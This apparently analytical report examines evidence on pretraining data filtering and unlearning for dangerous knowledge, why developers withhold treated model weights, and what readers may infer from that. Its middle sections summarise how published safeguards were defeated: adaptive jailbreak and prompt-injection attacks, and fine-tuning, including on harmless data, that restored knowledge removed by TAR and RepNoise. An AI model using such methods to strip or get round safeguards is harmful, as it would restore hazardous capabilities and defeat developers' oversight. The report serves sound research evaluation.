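The most detailed comparison used models with 800 million weights. With its modules deleted, GRAM performed about as poorly on the removed subjects as models never trained on that text, and about as well on general text. MaxEnt, an unlearning method that trains a finished model to give near-random predictions on forbidden text, also appeared to remove the subjects, but a little fine-tuning mostly restored them. When half the training text had no labels, the ratio on removed subjects was 0.60 for GRAM and 0.85 for filtering. GRAM therefore has an advantage when labels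 are poor, as they usually are.

Across the seven sizes, the ratio on removed subjects fell as models grew, for both filtering and GRAM, while performance on general text held steady. Roland and colleagues suggest that a small model mostly learns the general structure of language, which it can get from any text, whereas a large one would also learn facts found only in the missing documents.

The apparent gain in resistance to retraining is less convincing. Roland and colleagues attacked every model with the same half-million tokens per subject. Based on the data proportions they report, that was about a fifth of the smallest ordinary model's training data on each subject, but about 0.2% of the largest's. Larger models would look more resistant even if nothing about them had improved, and Roland and colleagues say they expected this pattern for that reason. O'Brien's team used about 600 times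 as many tokens in its longest attack.

The scaling experiment was also limited. Its models kept virology and lost cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, although Roland and colleagues describe the widening gap in their blog post as one on virology. They trained only one model of each kind at 2 billion weights and above. At 5 billion, GRAM did unexpectedly well on virology, which they attribute to their training settings, but with one run they cannot rule out luck. They also don't know whether the separation would survive the later training that turns a raw model into a chatbot.

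*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) found a similar trend in models trained on protein sequences instead of text, with between 8 million and 3 billion weights. Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse at tasks involving viruses, and the drop tended to be greater in larger models.

The published trends mostly favour filtering, in that a filtered model falls further behind an unfiltered model of the same size as both grow. But as Roland and colleagues acknowledge, bigger filtered models are still better than smaller ones at the subjects the filter was meant to remove. A large model stopped a third of the way through training can easily know more than a small one that finished. Someone trying to make a pathogen can use whatever the model still knows, however much the filter removed. Tests on a series of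 small models can therefore support the claim that a method works about as well as filtering at each size, and perhaps that it will continue to do so at larger sizes, but showing that a treated frontier model is safe to release requires testing that model.

### Anthropic's case against filtering

Anthropic has reached two rather different public conclusions about filtering, and outsiders have no checkpoints with which to examine either.

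The favourable result came from Chen, Tucker and colleagues in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (August 2025). They wanted to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, working from written rules, was the best of several classifiers they tried on artificial documents. It was too expensive to run on the whole training set, so they used a much smaller fine-tuned model, which did nearly as well.

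They then trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered and one on unfiltered data, with the same number of examples. The filter reduced accuracy on WMDP from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing gives 25%, they describe this as a 33% reduction:

(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) ≈ 0.33

Performance on general knowledge, prose and code did not drop significantly. Adding Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a second check slightly raised the model's score on the hazardous questions, even though it had been the best classifier on the artificial documents. A filter that does well on artificial documents can evidently do badly on real training data.

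The result is favourable but small. The unfiltered model scored less than nine points above guessing, so there was little knowledge for the filter to keep out. Chen, Tucker and colleagues did not test whether fine-tuning would restore that knowledge, and recommend that others do. They give the model's size only as "medium", so the result cannot be placed on a scaling curve.

The less favourable conclusion came in 2026, when Jerry Wei, who works on misuse safeguards at Anthropic, explained on X why the company had decided that filtering was not the right fit for chemical and biological weapons. Wei first acknowledged that filtering was attractive because if a model knew nothing useful about a dangerous subject, it would hardly matter whether someone jailbroke it or stole its weights.

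But Anthropic had found that removing only text directly about such weapons had relatively small effects on what its models could do. Removing a broader range of text gave mixed results. Wei thought more research might have improved these results, but that success would probably mean removing so much biology and chemistry that the models became much less useful to scientists. He was not sure the reduction in risk would justify this. He also expected filtering to become less effective as models did more of their own research with tools. Anthropic had tried filtering what the tools retrieved as well, but did not think this gave enough assurance. It preferred its Constitutional Classifiers, which it can update when somebody finds a new jailbreak. Wei left open the possibility that filtering might work better for subjects with few legitimate uses, such as papers on how to control AI systems.

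Kyle O'Brien, a lead author of Deep Ignorance, replied in a personal capacity. He welcomed the post but thought that other researchers needed more evidence before changing their minds about filtering. He wanted to know:

- how much dangerous knowledge the models lost compared with neighbouring, legitimate knowledge
- whether the filter was a simple list of words or had several stages
- whether Anthropic had tried to restore lost legitimate knowledge with further training on safe text
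- whether it had replaced the removed documents with harmless ones on related subjects
- whether the tests were textbook questions or practical tasks designed by experts
- whether Anthropic had run all these experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones

The question about replacement documents comes from the experience of O'Brien's team, which had replaced hazardous documents with extra ones on general biology. He reported that this prevented most of the damage to legitimate knowledge. If Anthropic didn't add replacements, its filter may have appeared to damage scientific knowledge more than filtering has to.

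O'Brien also disputed that developers must choose between a safe model and a useful one. A company could train a model on filtered data and give it to the general public, then offer registered biologists a copy trained further on the removed text. He guessed that more than 99% of users would need only the public version. GRAM is meant to provide both options with a single model.

Part of the disagreement is about which models need protecting. Wei was discussing a closed model that can search the web, with classifiers that check its inputs and outputs. Even a perfect filter would not stop such a model from reading about a pathogen online, so on this view Anthropic would need the classifiers anyway and filtering would add little. Rathi and Radford partly answer this by arguing that a model that lacks the knowledge has to reason about the subject at greater length, which gives a classifier more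 to catch. O'Brien was mainly concerned with open models, whose users can switch off any classifier and train away refusals. Filtering might not be worth its cost for Claude and still be one of the best defences for a model that anyone can download.

The two Anthropic conclusions may also be compatible. A fall of 2.9 points on a multiple-choice test is a small effect, and Wei was asking whether filtering could make a model unhelpful, which is a much higher standard. But this is a guess, because Wei gave no scores, model sizes or descriptions of the filters, and Anthropic does not appear to have published the experiments since. An outsider can't tell whether the narrow filter missed too much text, the models inferred what it removed, or they looked it up. A tester with a filtered checkpoint and its baseline could begin to separate these explanations by running both models with and without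 search tools and comparing their knowledge of neighbouring subjects.

Withholding therefore affects negative findings as well as positive ones, and negative findings may be harder to check. A sceptic who has a treated checkpoint needs only one successful attack, costing perhaps a few thousand dollars, to refute a claim that it resists attack. To refute a claim that filtering doesn't work well enough on a large model, the sceptic has to build a better filter and train a large model on the filtered data, which could cost millions. If developers published details of the failed filter, the next team could at least avoid repeating it.

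It also makes the public evidence lopsided. The encouraging results come from small models, mostly with papers and code, while a company with access to much larger models shared the discouraging one in a social media post. Wei deserves credit for sharing it, since companies seldom announce that a safety method disappointed them. But other developers might now drop filtering on Anthropic's word, or ignore the warning because it came without data, and neither decision would be well informed.

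O'Brien thought a good study of how filtering changes with scale would answer many of his questions. EleutherAI and Geodesic Research, the lab for compute-intensive safety research that O'Brien is building, had wanted to do one but lacked the computing power. He hoped to start in 2026, though perhaps not until the second half, and said he would be "over the moon" if Anthropic published its own work. By the estimates above, training one filtered and one unfiltered model with 70 billion weights would cost about $2.2 million before any repeats, which is a lot for a nonprofit but very little for Anthropic. The closest study so far is GRAM's series of seven model sizes, which stops at 5 billion weights and relied on Anthropic's computing power.

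## Withholding because released defences get broken in public

Developers may withhold checkpoints because other people would break the defences and publish the results. This reason is more embarrassing to give than hazard, trade secrets or cost.

Critics suspect that developers withhold weights to protect the credit they get for publishing a defence. Once a conference accepts a paper on a new defence, it helps the author's career whether or not the defence works, because few readers will ever test it. Releasing the checkpoint puts that credit at risk, because anyone can then download the model, defeat the defence and write a paper about it.

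### The author's payoff

The author gets the paper either way, so only what the release adds should affect the decision. Let p be the chance that the defence survives outside testing, g the extra gain from releasing a defence that survives, and L the loss from releasing one that fails. Releasing the checkpoint pays only if

p · g > (1 − p) · L

Suppose g = 1 and L = 3, so that a public failure hurts three times as much as a public success helps. The condition becomes p > 3(1 − p), or p > 0.75. An author who is 70% sure of the defence expects to lose 0.2 by releasing it (0.7 − 0.9), and one who is 80% sure expects to gain 0.2 (0.8 − 0.6). The first author may therefore keep the checkpoint private while sincerely believing the paper.

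These values of g and L are only an illustration. The inequality also assumes that somebody will seriously test every released checkpoint. If the chance of a serious test is t, and an untested defence earns its author as much as one that survived, the condition is

[1 − t(1 − p)] · g > t(1 − p) · L

With the same gain and loss but t = 0.3, releasing is worthwhile whenever p is above about 17%. Authors therefore need to worry about a public break only if a test is fairly likely, which depends on how attackers choose their targets.

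### How attackers chose their targets

Most of the history of broken defences concerns adversarial examples, images that a classifier gets wrong because of changes a person would hardly notice. Researchers have proposed defences for over a decade, and *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes a "persistent cycle" in which other researchers break them with attacks designed to defeat them.

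In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined every defence at ICLR 2018 whose developers said it could resist an attacker with full access to the model, except two whose developers offered mathematical proofs. Of the nine they examined, they broke six completely and one partly. These seven made the classifier's weaknesses harder for standard attacks to find but didn't remove them. One team had dismissed a stronger attack on its defence as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues carried one out, and the classifier's accuracy under attack fell from 32.8% to zero.

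Withholding code gave little protection in this study. Only four of the nine papers had complete public code at the time. Athalye and colleagues wrote their own versions of the defences and broke three of the four that had code and four of the five that didn't, counting the partial break. But these were image classifiers, which are cheap to retrain. Rebuilding a large language model costs far more, so withholding a checkpoint protects a frontier developer much better than it protected researchers in 2018.

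Two years later, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, broke all thirteen defences they selected, at least in part. They chose defences that illustrated distinct ideas, from papers accepted at leading machine-learning conferences. They didn't require code, but all thirteen teams had either published theirs or supplied it on request. The study therefore doesn't show whether a defence would have survived if its team had refused to share code. Tramèr and colleagues reported on every defence they initially selected, so they didn't leave out any that survived.

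A missing checkpoint did prevent one test of ME-Net, a defence that discards many of an image's pixels at random and reconstructs the picture before classifying it. Its developers had strengthened one version by also training it on attacked images, and Tramèr and colleagues cut that version's accuracy under attack from 50% to 32%. Another strengthened version reconstructed pictures more slowly and would have taken about ten years of processor time to train. Tramèr and colleagues could not get a trained copy, so they did not test it. The obstacle was training time, and nothing suggests that ME-Net's developers were hiding anything.

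A more recent paper, *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025), is the clearest case of selecting defences by whether their code was available. The researchers wanted a large set of published defences on which to test whether AI agents could break them. They searched 612,495 papers and found 1,652 that seemed to propose defences against adversarial examples. They then dropped papers that did not link to code and, after checking the rest by hand and removing near-duplicates, kept 211. They could not get most of the code to run within a few hours, usually because it depended on outdated software or lacked instructions, which left 46 papers. Some of the 1,652 were false positives or variants of one another, so these figures don't show how many papers lacked code, but a defence without code could not be included, however weak it was.

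The best agent in that study broke 21% of the real defences. Models have become much better at this kind of work since early 2025, so anyone releasing a checkpoint now should expect automated attackers as well as human ones, which raises t in the inequality.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve defences meant to protect language models from jailbreaks and prompt injections. They chose the defences to cover a wide range of techniques and did not mention the availability of code or weights as a criterion. One was Google's Model Armor, a proprietary filter, which they got past more than 90% of the time.

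Most of the twelve defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but Nasr and colleagues raised the rate above 90% for most of them. The rate against Meta-SecAlign rose from 2% on a standard set of attacks to 96%, and the rate against circuit breakers reached 100%. PIGuard, the most resistant of the filters, still let through 71% of attacks. In a separate contest with $20,000 in prizes, more than 500 people attacked a range of defences and models, and together they beat every challenge.

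Keeping the design secret helped a little in the case of MELON, a defence that runs the model a second time with a different instruction and compares the results. Attacks succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know about the second run, and 95% of the time when they did.

Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, and they warn against using their figures to rank the defences. But most of their attacks needed only the ability to send text and observe the result. A company that sells access to its model can't avoid such tests by withholding the weights, though it can avoid the retraining tests that reveal whether unlearning has removed anything. So if fear of a public break explains any withholding, it should matter most for claims about unlearning and tamper resistance.

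### TAR and RepNoise

*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) re-examined in detail two released safeguards of this kind, TAR and RepNoise. RepNoise, by Domenic Rosati and colleagues, trains a model until its internal activations on harmful questions resemble random noise. Qi and colleagues chose these two because both teams had said clearly which attackers they were defending against and what would count as failure. Both teams had also published their checkpoints, which Qi and colleagues used.

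RepNoise's developers reported that the model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after hostile fine-tuning on up to 10,000 examples. Their code always presented the examples in the same order, so repeating the test produced the same result. Qi and colleagues reproduced the published result, then shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times. At two of the three learning rates tested, the worst of the five runs left the model almost as harmful as the undefended Llama 2.

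Repeating the attacks also undermined TAR. The defended model scored about 25% on the WMDP biology questions, no better than guessing. Qi and colleagues reran three attacks from the original evaluation, in which two had failed completely and the third had raised the score to about 45%. They used the same code but ran each attack five times, and the best run of each raised the score above 60%, close to that of the original Llama 3. The attacks became more reliable when Qi and colleagues used a standard training library or changed the training settings slightly.

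Testers could get some of the knowledge without retraining the model. An early TAR checkpoint scored above 45% when they put the questions in Llama 3's usual chat format and read its full answers. TAR's second version fixed this flaw but had become overcautious about harmless biology questions.

Training on harmless data was enough to undo much of both defences. The RepNoise model largely recovered its ability to answer harmful questions after fine-tuning on 100 innocuous examples, and the TAR model recovered much of its score after training on text it was not meant to forget. The safeguards had probably only hidden the material, as with the circuit breakers in Deep Ignorance.

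Qi and colleagues also objected to how the TAR team summarised its results. The main figure was an average over 28 attacks, 20 of which used the same approach on the same dataset with different settings. Two of the 28 trained a small adapter instead of the whole model, and the TAR team had itself found that this largely defeated the safeguard. Those two failures had little effect on the average, even though an attacker needs only one method that works.

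Neither team appears to have published a separate reply, and the exchange seems to have been more cooperative than hostile. TAR's developers asked Qi and colleagues to report results for the second checkpoint, and they did. Qi and colleagues consulted both teams to check that they had re-implemented the methods correctly, and thanked members of both for their comments. They also credited both methods as early progress on a hard problem and thought improved versions might do better.

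TAR's developers reduced their claim. In the preprint of *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), they said that adversaries could not remove the safeguards even after thousands of steps of fine-tuning. In the ICLR version, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2025) claimed hundreds of steps and counted 26 attacks. Judging only by the timing, the criticism may have prompted the change. They still reported a large advantage over older methods. After attack, TAR averaged 35.2% on the biology questions, compared with 64.9% for the older method RMU, although TAR also lost far more general knowledge.

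Without the released checkpoints, most of these flaws would have been much harder to find.

### Which failures become public

Defences with released checkpoints can easily look worse than withheld ones, even when they are equally good. Suppose there are 100 of each, and 80 in each group would fail a serious test. Researchers test 60 of the released defences and find a way to test 10 of the withheld ones, choosing at random within each group. On average, they will report 48 failures among the released defences and 8 among the withheld ones. Someone who counted published breaks would think the withheld defences were six times safer.

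Of the twelve projects compared earlier in this report, seven released treated weights, and outsiders have since published serious failures of four of them: RMU, circuit breakers, TAR and Meta-SecAlign. Outsiders can't run retraining attacks on the actual checkpoints behind the three Anthropic-linked papers, so those checkpoints have no comparable record of failure. They may be better, but they would lack that record even if they weren't.

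Attackers choose targets partly by where a defence was published and how precise its claims are, as well as by whether its code and weights are available. Tramèr and colleagues considered only papers from leading conferences, and Qi and colleagues looked for precise claims. Both criteria make it more likely that careful work will be tested. A vague claim in an obscure paper can go untested for years because nobody thinks it is worth refuting or can say what would refute it.

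There are also few attackers. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher who has worked at Google and Anthropic, is an author of all five re-evaluations described here. These re-evaluations are good evidence that published defences often fail, but much weaker evidence about how often a typical released checkpoint gets tested, because they partly reflect what one researcher and his collaborators found interesting.

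### Credit and reputation

In *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, published alongside the thirteen-defence study, Carlini (2020) argued that authors are "not incentivised" to test their own work thoroughly. Good attacks take time, and nobody requires them. Someone who has spent six months on a defence gains nothing by breaking it, because conferences don't accept negative results. Carlini did not accuse anyone of setting out to do a bad evaluation.

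Reviewers often fail to catch broken defences. Carlini estimated that each major machine-learning conference was receiving 50 to 100 papers on such defences, far more than the available experts could check, so a few broken ones would get through by luck. Reviewers also tended to reject papers that made modest claims about a limited kind of attacker. This gave researchers a reason to claim more than their evidence supported, which made a later public failure more likely.

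This supports the first half of the critics' argument, that authors can benefit from a defence that doesn't work, but not the second. Carlini was explaining why authors test their defences too weakly, and the authors he was discussing had all shared their code.

The rewards for attackers are smaller than the critics' argument suggests. According to Carlini and colleagues, academics don't usually regard breaking a single defence as a research contribution, so attack papers tend to break eight or more at once. Carlini recalled in a later retrospective that reviewers of one of his early attack papers, on the robustness of neural networks, complained of "limited novelty". He said in an interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *The Adversarial Mind* that people who know how easy something is won't write papers to point that out. An author who releases one checkpoint may have less to fear from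 a paper devoted to breaking it than from one that breaks a dozen defences together.

However, an attack can take very little time. *Realtime Screen Recording of Breaking a Defense to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini, 2020) records the whole process of breaking a defence that was about to appear at a major computer security conference. The attack took roughly two hours. The defence's developers had provided the source code, knowing, or at least able to guess, that someone would probably use it to break the defence.

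Defence authors have said little about how public breaks affected them. Tramèr and colleagues contacted all thirteen teams before submitting their paper. Twelve acknowledged that the attacks worked, and one did not respond. This suggests that most authors accept a break reasonably well in private, but we can't tell from it whether they lost grants, jobs or the confidence of colleagues. There seems to be no published comparison of citations or acceptance rates for attack and defence papers. Without such evidence, L could be large or close to zero.

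The available cases suggest that a broken defence often does little harm to an academic's reputation. ICLR 2025 published both the TAR paper and the paper that broke TAR. By early 2025, Carlini and colleagues had counted more than thirty peer-reviewed defences against adversarial examples that researchers had shown to be ineffective, and people were still submitting new ones. A failed defence may not be much of a disgrace when nearly everyone's eventually fails.

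### Why many authors release anyway

A defence that survives public attack can earn a lasting reputation. Aleksander Mądry and colleagues wrote one of the four ICLR 2018 papers with public code. It proposed a form of adversarial training, in which the classifier learns from images altered to fool it. Athalye and colleagues attacked this defence but could not invalidate its claims. The classifier kept 47% accuracy under attack, while most of the others fell below 10%. Eight years later, *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* still describes adversarial training as robust in practice, though it scales poorly to large models and reduces accuracy on ordinary images. Mądry later co-authored the thirteen-defence study, which broke other people's defences.

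A released defence that fails may still get more use, and bring its authors more attention, than one nobody can run. Other researchers build on the released defence, compare their methods with it and find out why it failed. Meta gave this kind of reason for publishing Meta-SecAlign, and O'Brien's team invited people to attack its filtered models. Nasr and colleagues urge authors to publish their code and make a defence easy to attack, because its designers are often well placed to find its flaws but rarely find all of them.

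Two of the nine defences that Athalye and colleagues tested survived. An author who took that as a fair estimate would put p at about 0.22 and, by the inequality with g = 1, should release the checkpoint only if L is below about 0.29. Yet many authors do release. Perhaps they expect to lose much less from a failure than they would gain from a success, or perhaps they think their own defence is better than most, which fits Carlini's account of authors who tested too weakly and believed the results. Some may think that releasing the model is part of doing science, whatever it does to their careers.

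A company faces different risks from a public break. The break may hurt its reputation by worrying customers and regulators, and it can also help criminals attack people who use the product. This security risk would justify withholding weights even if the company did not care about its reputation.

The companies discussed here seem willing to disclose failures in their own defences. Anthropic announced that four people had passed every level of its jailbreak challenge, and paid them. Google DeepMind researchers helped to break Google's own Model Armor, and several of them had also worked on the company's paper about defending Gemini. But in challenges and internal tests, a company chooses the system, the timing and often the rules, and it can fix a flaw before announcing it. It loses that control when it publishes weights. A developer could therefore be willing to report its own failures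 and still not want strangers to search for them without time pressure.

Fear of a public break is a possible but not especially good explanation for the missing weights in the three Anthropic-linked papers on small models. The teams published code that a sceptic could use to train a similar model cheaply, which they would be unlikely to do if they wanted to avoid scrutiny. Neglect or a general company rule is at least as good an explanation.

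This explanation is mostly inference. There is documented evidence that published defences often fail, that authors have little incentive to discover this themselves, and that at least one large re-evaluation excluded papers without code. But none of the teams in the twelve cases has said it withheld anything for fear of a public break. Few people would admit to that, so their silence is weak evidence either way. A developer's response to a private request for access would be more informative. A developer worried only about misuse could host the checkpoint on its own servers, let outside testers attack it there, and allow them to publish whether the defence held. One worried about its reputation would want to decide whether the result was published.

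## What a reader may infer from withheld weights

Readers rarely learn why a developer withheld its weights, but they still have to decide how far to believe its claim. If nobody outside the developer has tested the claim, they can give it little credit without treating the missing weights as evidence that it is false.

### The case for giving little credit

In an unlearning paper, the developer usually picks the benchmark, runs the attacks and decides when to stop them. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) similarly objects that frontier developers who make voluntary safety commitments define safety, judge whether they have met their own definition and interpret the results, while outsiders see only what the companies choose to disclose. Flaws can go unnoticed this way even when developers are honest, as with RepNoise, whose flaw was found only when another team tested the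 checkpoint.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues more broadly that companies' public claims about the risk of people losing control of AI are too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. Cotra works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, but was writing in a personal capacity. She thinks the field needs much more concrete evidence, and that companies and outside investigators should publish it in enough detail for other scientists to form their own views. Readers may have to trust that an investigator isn't lying, but in her view they shouldn't have to trust the investigator's judgement on hard scientific questions.

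Publication would help competitors learn about one another's methods, which they do mainly through public documents because sharing details in private is legally and socially difficult. It would also involve scientists outside the companies, who could be harmed by a catastrophe but have much less to gain than employees do from moving fast. Everyone could also judge the evaluators, which would make it hard for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one.

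Cotra's argument applies fairly well to model weights, though she wasn't writing about them. The claim that a model has lost its knowledge of virology is more precise than most of the claims she criticises. Outsiders could test it if they had the weights, which already exist.

But she accepts that investigators have to redact trade secrets, so her standard doesn't require publishing everything. When METR investigated how OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face's systems, its report described the methods in an appendix but left out the prompts and code. A developer that keeps its weights private could similarly publish every attack it ran, with the settings, the number of repeats and the model's raw answers. That would deserve more credit than a table of final scores, but readers would still depend on the developer to have thought of the right attacks.

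### Innocent reasons for silence

Researchers often fail to share their materials for mundane reasons. In 2005 a team requested the data behind 141 psychology papers, and 73% of the researchers they contacted did not provide it, although all had signed a statement that they would. *Willingness to Share Research Data* (Wicherts, Bakker and Molenaar, 2011) examined 49 of the papers. In 28 cases the researchers had shared nothing. In thirteen of these they never replied, in three they had lost the data or had no time to retrieve it, and in twelve they promised to send it later but still hadn't after six years. Those who promised to send it later commonly said that the data wasn't readily available or that they first had to write a guide to it. No one in the 28 cases cited ethics or proprietary rights.

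Papers by researchers who withheld their data looked worse. They contained about half of the statistical results that Wicherts and colleagues checked, but 36 of the 49 misreported ones. Seven papers presented a result as statistically significant when their own figures showed it was not, and the researchers shared data for none of the seven.

However, the pattern has not held up well. *Data sharing upon request and statistical consistency errors in psychology* (Claesen, Vanpaemel and colleagues, 2023) repeated the study on a larger set of papers, tried many reasonable analyses, and found no robust link between withholding data and making errors. Three large studies by another team had also found no convincing link. All these studies counted only errors visible in the published text, since nobody can reanalyse data they don't have, so they don't rule out worse mistakes in the hidden data.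 But they do give reason not to assume that people who don't share have something to hide.

Readers who judge missing weights too harshly may also reward the wrong companies. According to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI disclose evaluations of how well their safeguards work. If readers mark down Anthropic and OpenAI for withholding the weights of their main models but ignore companies that publish no such evaluations, a company can most safely avoid criticism by not publishing any.

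### When silence signals the worst

Economists have studied a similar problem, in which a seller knows how good a product is and the buyer doesn't. Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) describes a salesman who may conceal facts about his product but can't misstate them. If telling the buyer costs nothing and the buyer can detect any withholding, the buyer should adopt "extreme skepticism" and assume that whatever the salesman hides is very unfavourable. The salesman then does best by disclosing everything. Sanford Grossman reached the same conclusion that year, and economists call it the unravelling result.

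Quality here means how well a developer's claim would survive outside testing, from 0 (worthless) to 1 (holds completely). Suppose that quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across developers, that each developer knows the quality of its own claim, and that readers can learn it only if the developer releases the weights.

If every developer withheld its weights, readers would assume an average quality of 0.5, and every developer above 0.5 would gain by releasing. The remaining developers would average 0.25, so those above 0.25 would release too. The average would then fall to 0.125, and the process would continue until only the worst developer had no reason to release.

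This result is the best theoretical support for treating withheld weights as an admission that the claims are weak. But Dranove and Jin's survey *Quality Disclosure and Certification: Theory and Practice* lists eight assumptions behind it, many of them strong, and notes that voluntary disclosure is incomplete in many real markets. Restaurants, for instance, did not usually publish their hygiene reports until regulators made them.

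### What a cost changes

One of those assumptions is that disclosure costs the firm nothing. Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that when disclosure is costly, for example because it reveals something useful to competitors, some firms with fairly good news also withhold it.

Let c be the cost to the developer of releasing its weights, in the same units as quality. It can include the hazard and the loss of trade secrets, as far as the developer cares about them. A developer of quality q gets q − c by releasing. If everyone below some threshold t withholds, readers will credit a withheld claim with the average quality of that group, which is t/2. A developer exactly at the threshold does equally well either way:

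t − c = t/2, so t = 2c

At a cost of 0.1, the threshold is 0.2, so only the worst fifth of developers withhold. Their average quality is 0.1, so a reader who sees no weights should think much less of the claim. At a cost of 0.4, the threshold is 0.8, and four fifths of developers withhold. Their average quality is 0.4, only slightly below the 0.5 a reader would have assumed before knowing whether the weights were available. Once the cost reaches 0.5, nobody releases, and the reader learns nothing from the missing weights.

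The calculation assumes that release costs every developer the same. That is roughly right for trade secrets, since a competitor gains about as much from a commercial model whether or not its unlearning worked. It is wrong for hazard, because releasing a model is more dangerous if the unlearning failed. Suppose the cost falls steadily from 0.8 for a worthless treatment to nothing for a perfect one, which still averages 0.4 across all developers. Then

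t − 0.8(1 − t) = t/2, so t ≈ 0.62

and the withheld claims have an average quality of about 0.31 instead of 0.4. A developer who withholds because it fears residual knowledge has given readers more reason to doubt the unlearning than one who withholds to protect a product.

Costs can also be highest for the developers with the most to show. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, models a laboratory that has found a dangerous capability in its model and must decide whether to warn the public. The warning helps defenders, but it also suggests to a rival that the laboratory is ahead, and the rival may speed up. The laboratory issues the warning only if

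k ≤ b − K · x

where k is the cost of preparing the warning, b is the laboratory's benefit from issuing it, x is the chance that the rival speeds up in response, and K is what the laboratory would then lose. Since K is larger for a more advanced laboratory, advanced laboratories withhold warnings more often whenever there is some chance that the rival will respond. Ding's model concerns warnings and research progress, so it doesn't show that withheld unlearning claims are good. But it does show that a reader can't assume the worst about a silent developer without considering what disclosure would cost it.

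### Doubt about whether evidence exists

Unravelling can fail even when disclosure is free. Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) offers two theories of why managers withhold information that would not help a competitor. In the better-known theory, outsiders don't know whether the manager has any information, so a manager with bad news can keep quiet and pass for one with no news.

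Suppose that a developer has run a decisive test with probability p, and that publishing the result costs nothing. Developers with results below t stay silent, as do all those who never ran the test. The threshold equals the average quality of the whole silent group:

t = [(1 − p) · ½ + p · t · (t/2)] / [(1 − p) + p · t]

The untested developers have an average quality of 0.5, and the tested ones who keep quiet have an average of t/2. The solution is

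t = √(1 − p) / (1 + √(1 − p))

If 75% of developers have run the test, readers should infer a quality of 1/3 for a developer that doesn't disclose a result. If 96% have, the figure falls to 1/6, and it approaches zero as testing becomes universal. Dye later found in *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures* that firms withhold less as investors become more likely to know whether the firm has received information.

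If a paper reports a score for a treated model, the developer had that model, even if it has since deleted the file. But the developer may never have trained a matched baseline or run a relearning test that the paper doesn't mention. It can easily clear up this doubt by stating what it did not do. Anthropic did this in its 2025 paper on filtering, acknowledging that nobody had tested whether fine-tuning would bring the knowledge back.

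### Open models and frontier models

An academic group that applies unlearning to a downloadable model loses almost nothing by releasing the result, so 0.1 may even be too high an estimate of its loss. For Claude or Gemini, the treated checkpoint is the product, and the loss from releasing it is probably well above 0.5. Withholding the weights is therefore much stronger evidence against an academic group's claim than against a commercial developer's.

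The pattern of releases in the twelve cases compared earlier fits this. A reader can update on such patterns with Bayes' rule:

odds after = odds before × (chance of withholding if the claim is sound) / (chance of withholding if it is unsound)

Suppose a reader is 70% confident in each of two claims, one from an academic group and one from a frontier company, and neither developer releases the weights. If academic groups withhold the weights for 20% of sound treatments of open models and 60% of unsound ones, the reader's confidence in the academic claim should fall to about 44%. If frontier companies withhold them for 98% of sound treatments and all unsound ones, confidence in the company's claim should stay at about 70%. I made up these percentages, but the difference between the two cases doesn't depend on their exact values.

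Missing weights should barely change a reader's initial estimate of how likely a frontier developer's claim is to be true. The record of published defences suggests that this estimate should be low, not 70%. Critics are therefore often right to give a frontier claim little credit, but the reason is that strong claims about robustness tend to fail, and without the weights readers can't confirm that this one is an exception.

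It is harder to know what to infer when the withheld weights belong to the small models in the three papers with ties to Anthropic. Releasing them would apparently have few drawbacks, so withholding them counts against the claims. But if the company has a general rule against publishing weights, the researchers would have withheld good and bad checkpoints alike, and readers could infer nothing from it. The published code counts in the claims' favour, so it seems fair to trust them only slightly less than if the weights were public.

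### Developers who don't know and readers who don't mind

The calculations so far assume that developers know how good their own treatments are. Many probably don't, because they tested too weakly and believed the results. Suppose that a developer's private estimate is exactly right half the time and a random number the other half, and that the developer can't tell which. With a release cost of 0.1, developers with estimates below 0.4 withhold. Their average quality is 0.35:

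½ × 0.2 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.35

With perfect self-knowledge it was only 0.1. Badly informed developers withhold some good work and release some bad work, so readers should draw weaker conclusions from either decision. A developer may also prefer to stay uninformed. Dranove and Jin give the example of a drug company that might limit its studies of side effects if it had to publish all the findings.

The theory also assumes that readers penalise silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* with a simple game in which one player could disclose private information to another. The informed players tended to disclose favourable information and withhold the rest. Many of the other players were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback about what it had concealed. Readers of safety papers seldom get feedback on how a withheld checkpoint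 would have performed.

If half of all readers credit a claim with 0.5 even when its weights are withheld, a developer who would lose 0.1 by releasing the weights will withhold them whenever the claim's quality is below about 0.47. Nearly half of developers then withhold, instead of a fifth. The average quality of their claims is about 0.23, so readers who ignore the withholding give those claims too much credit, while a reader who assumed that only the worst fifth were withholding would give them too little.

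Some high-quality sellers also stay silent because they don't need to prove themselves. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) cites research finding that top business schools were the least likely to disclose their rankings, and that restaurants with the highest hygiene ratings didn't disclose them either. A well-known AI developer might likewise withhold weights because it feels its reputation is enough. That would be innocent, but a reader who doesn't already trust the developer has no reason to accept its reputation in place of a test.

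### Telling the motives apart

A reader can learn the most from how a developer responds to an offer that removes its stated reason for withholding the weights but could still produce a bad result for it. For example, a verifier could offer to test the model on the company's own servers, under terms that require keeping the weights secret but allow publishing the result.

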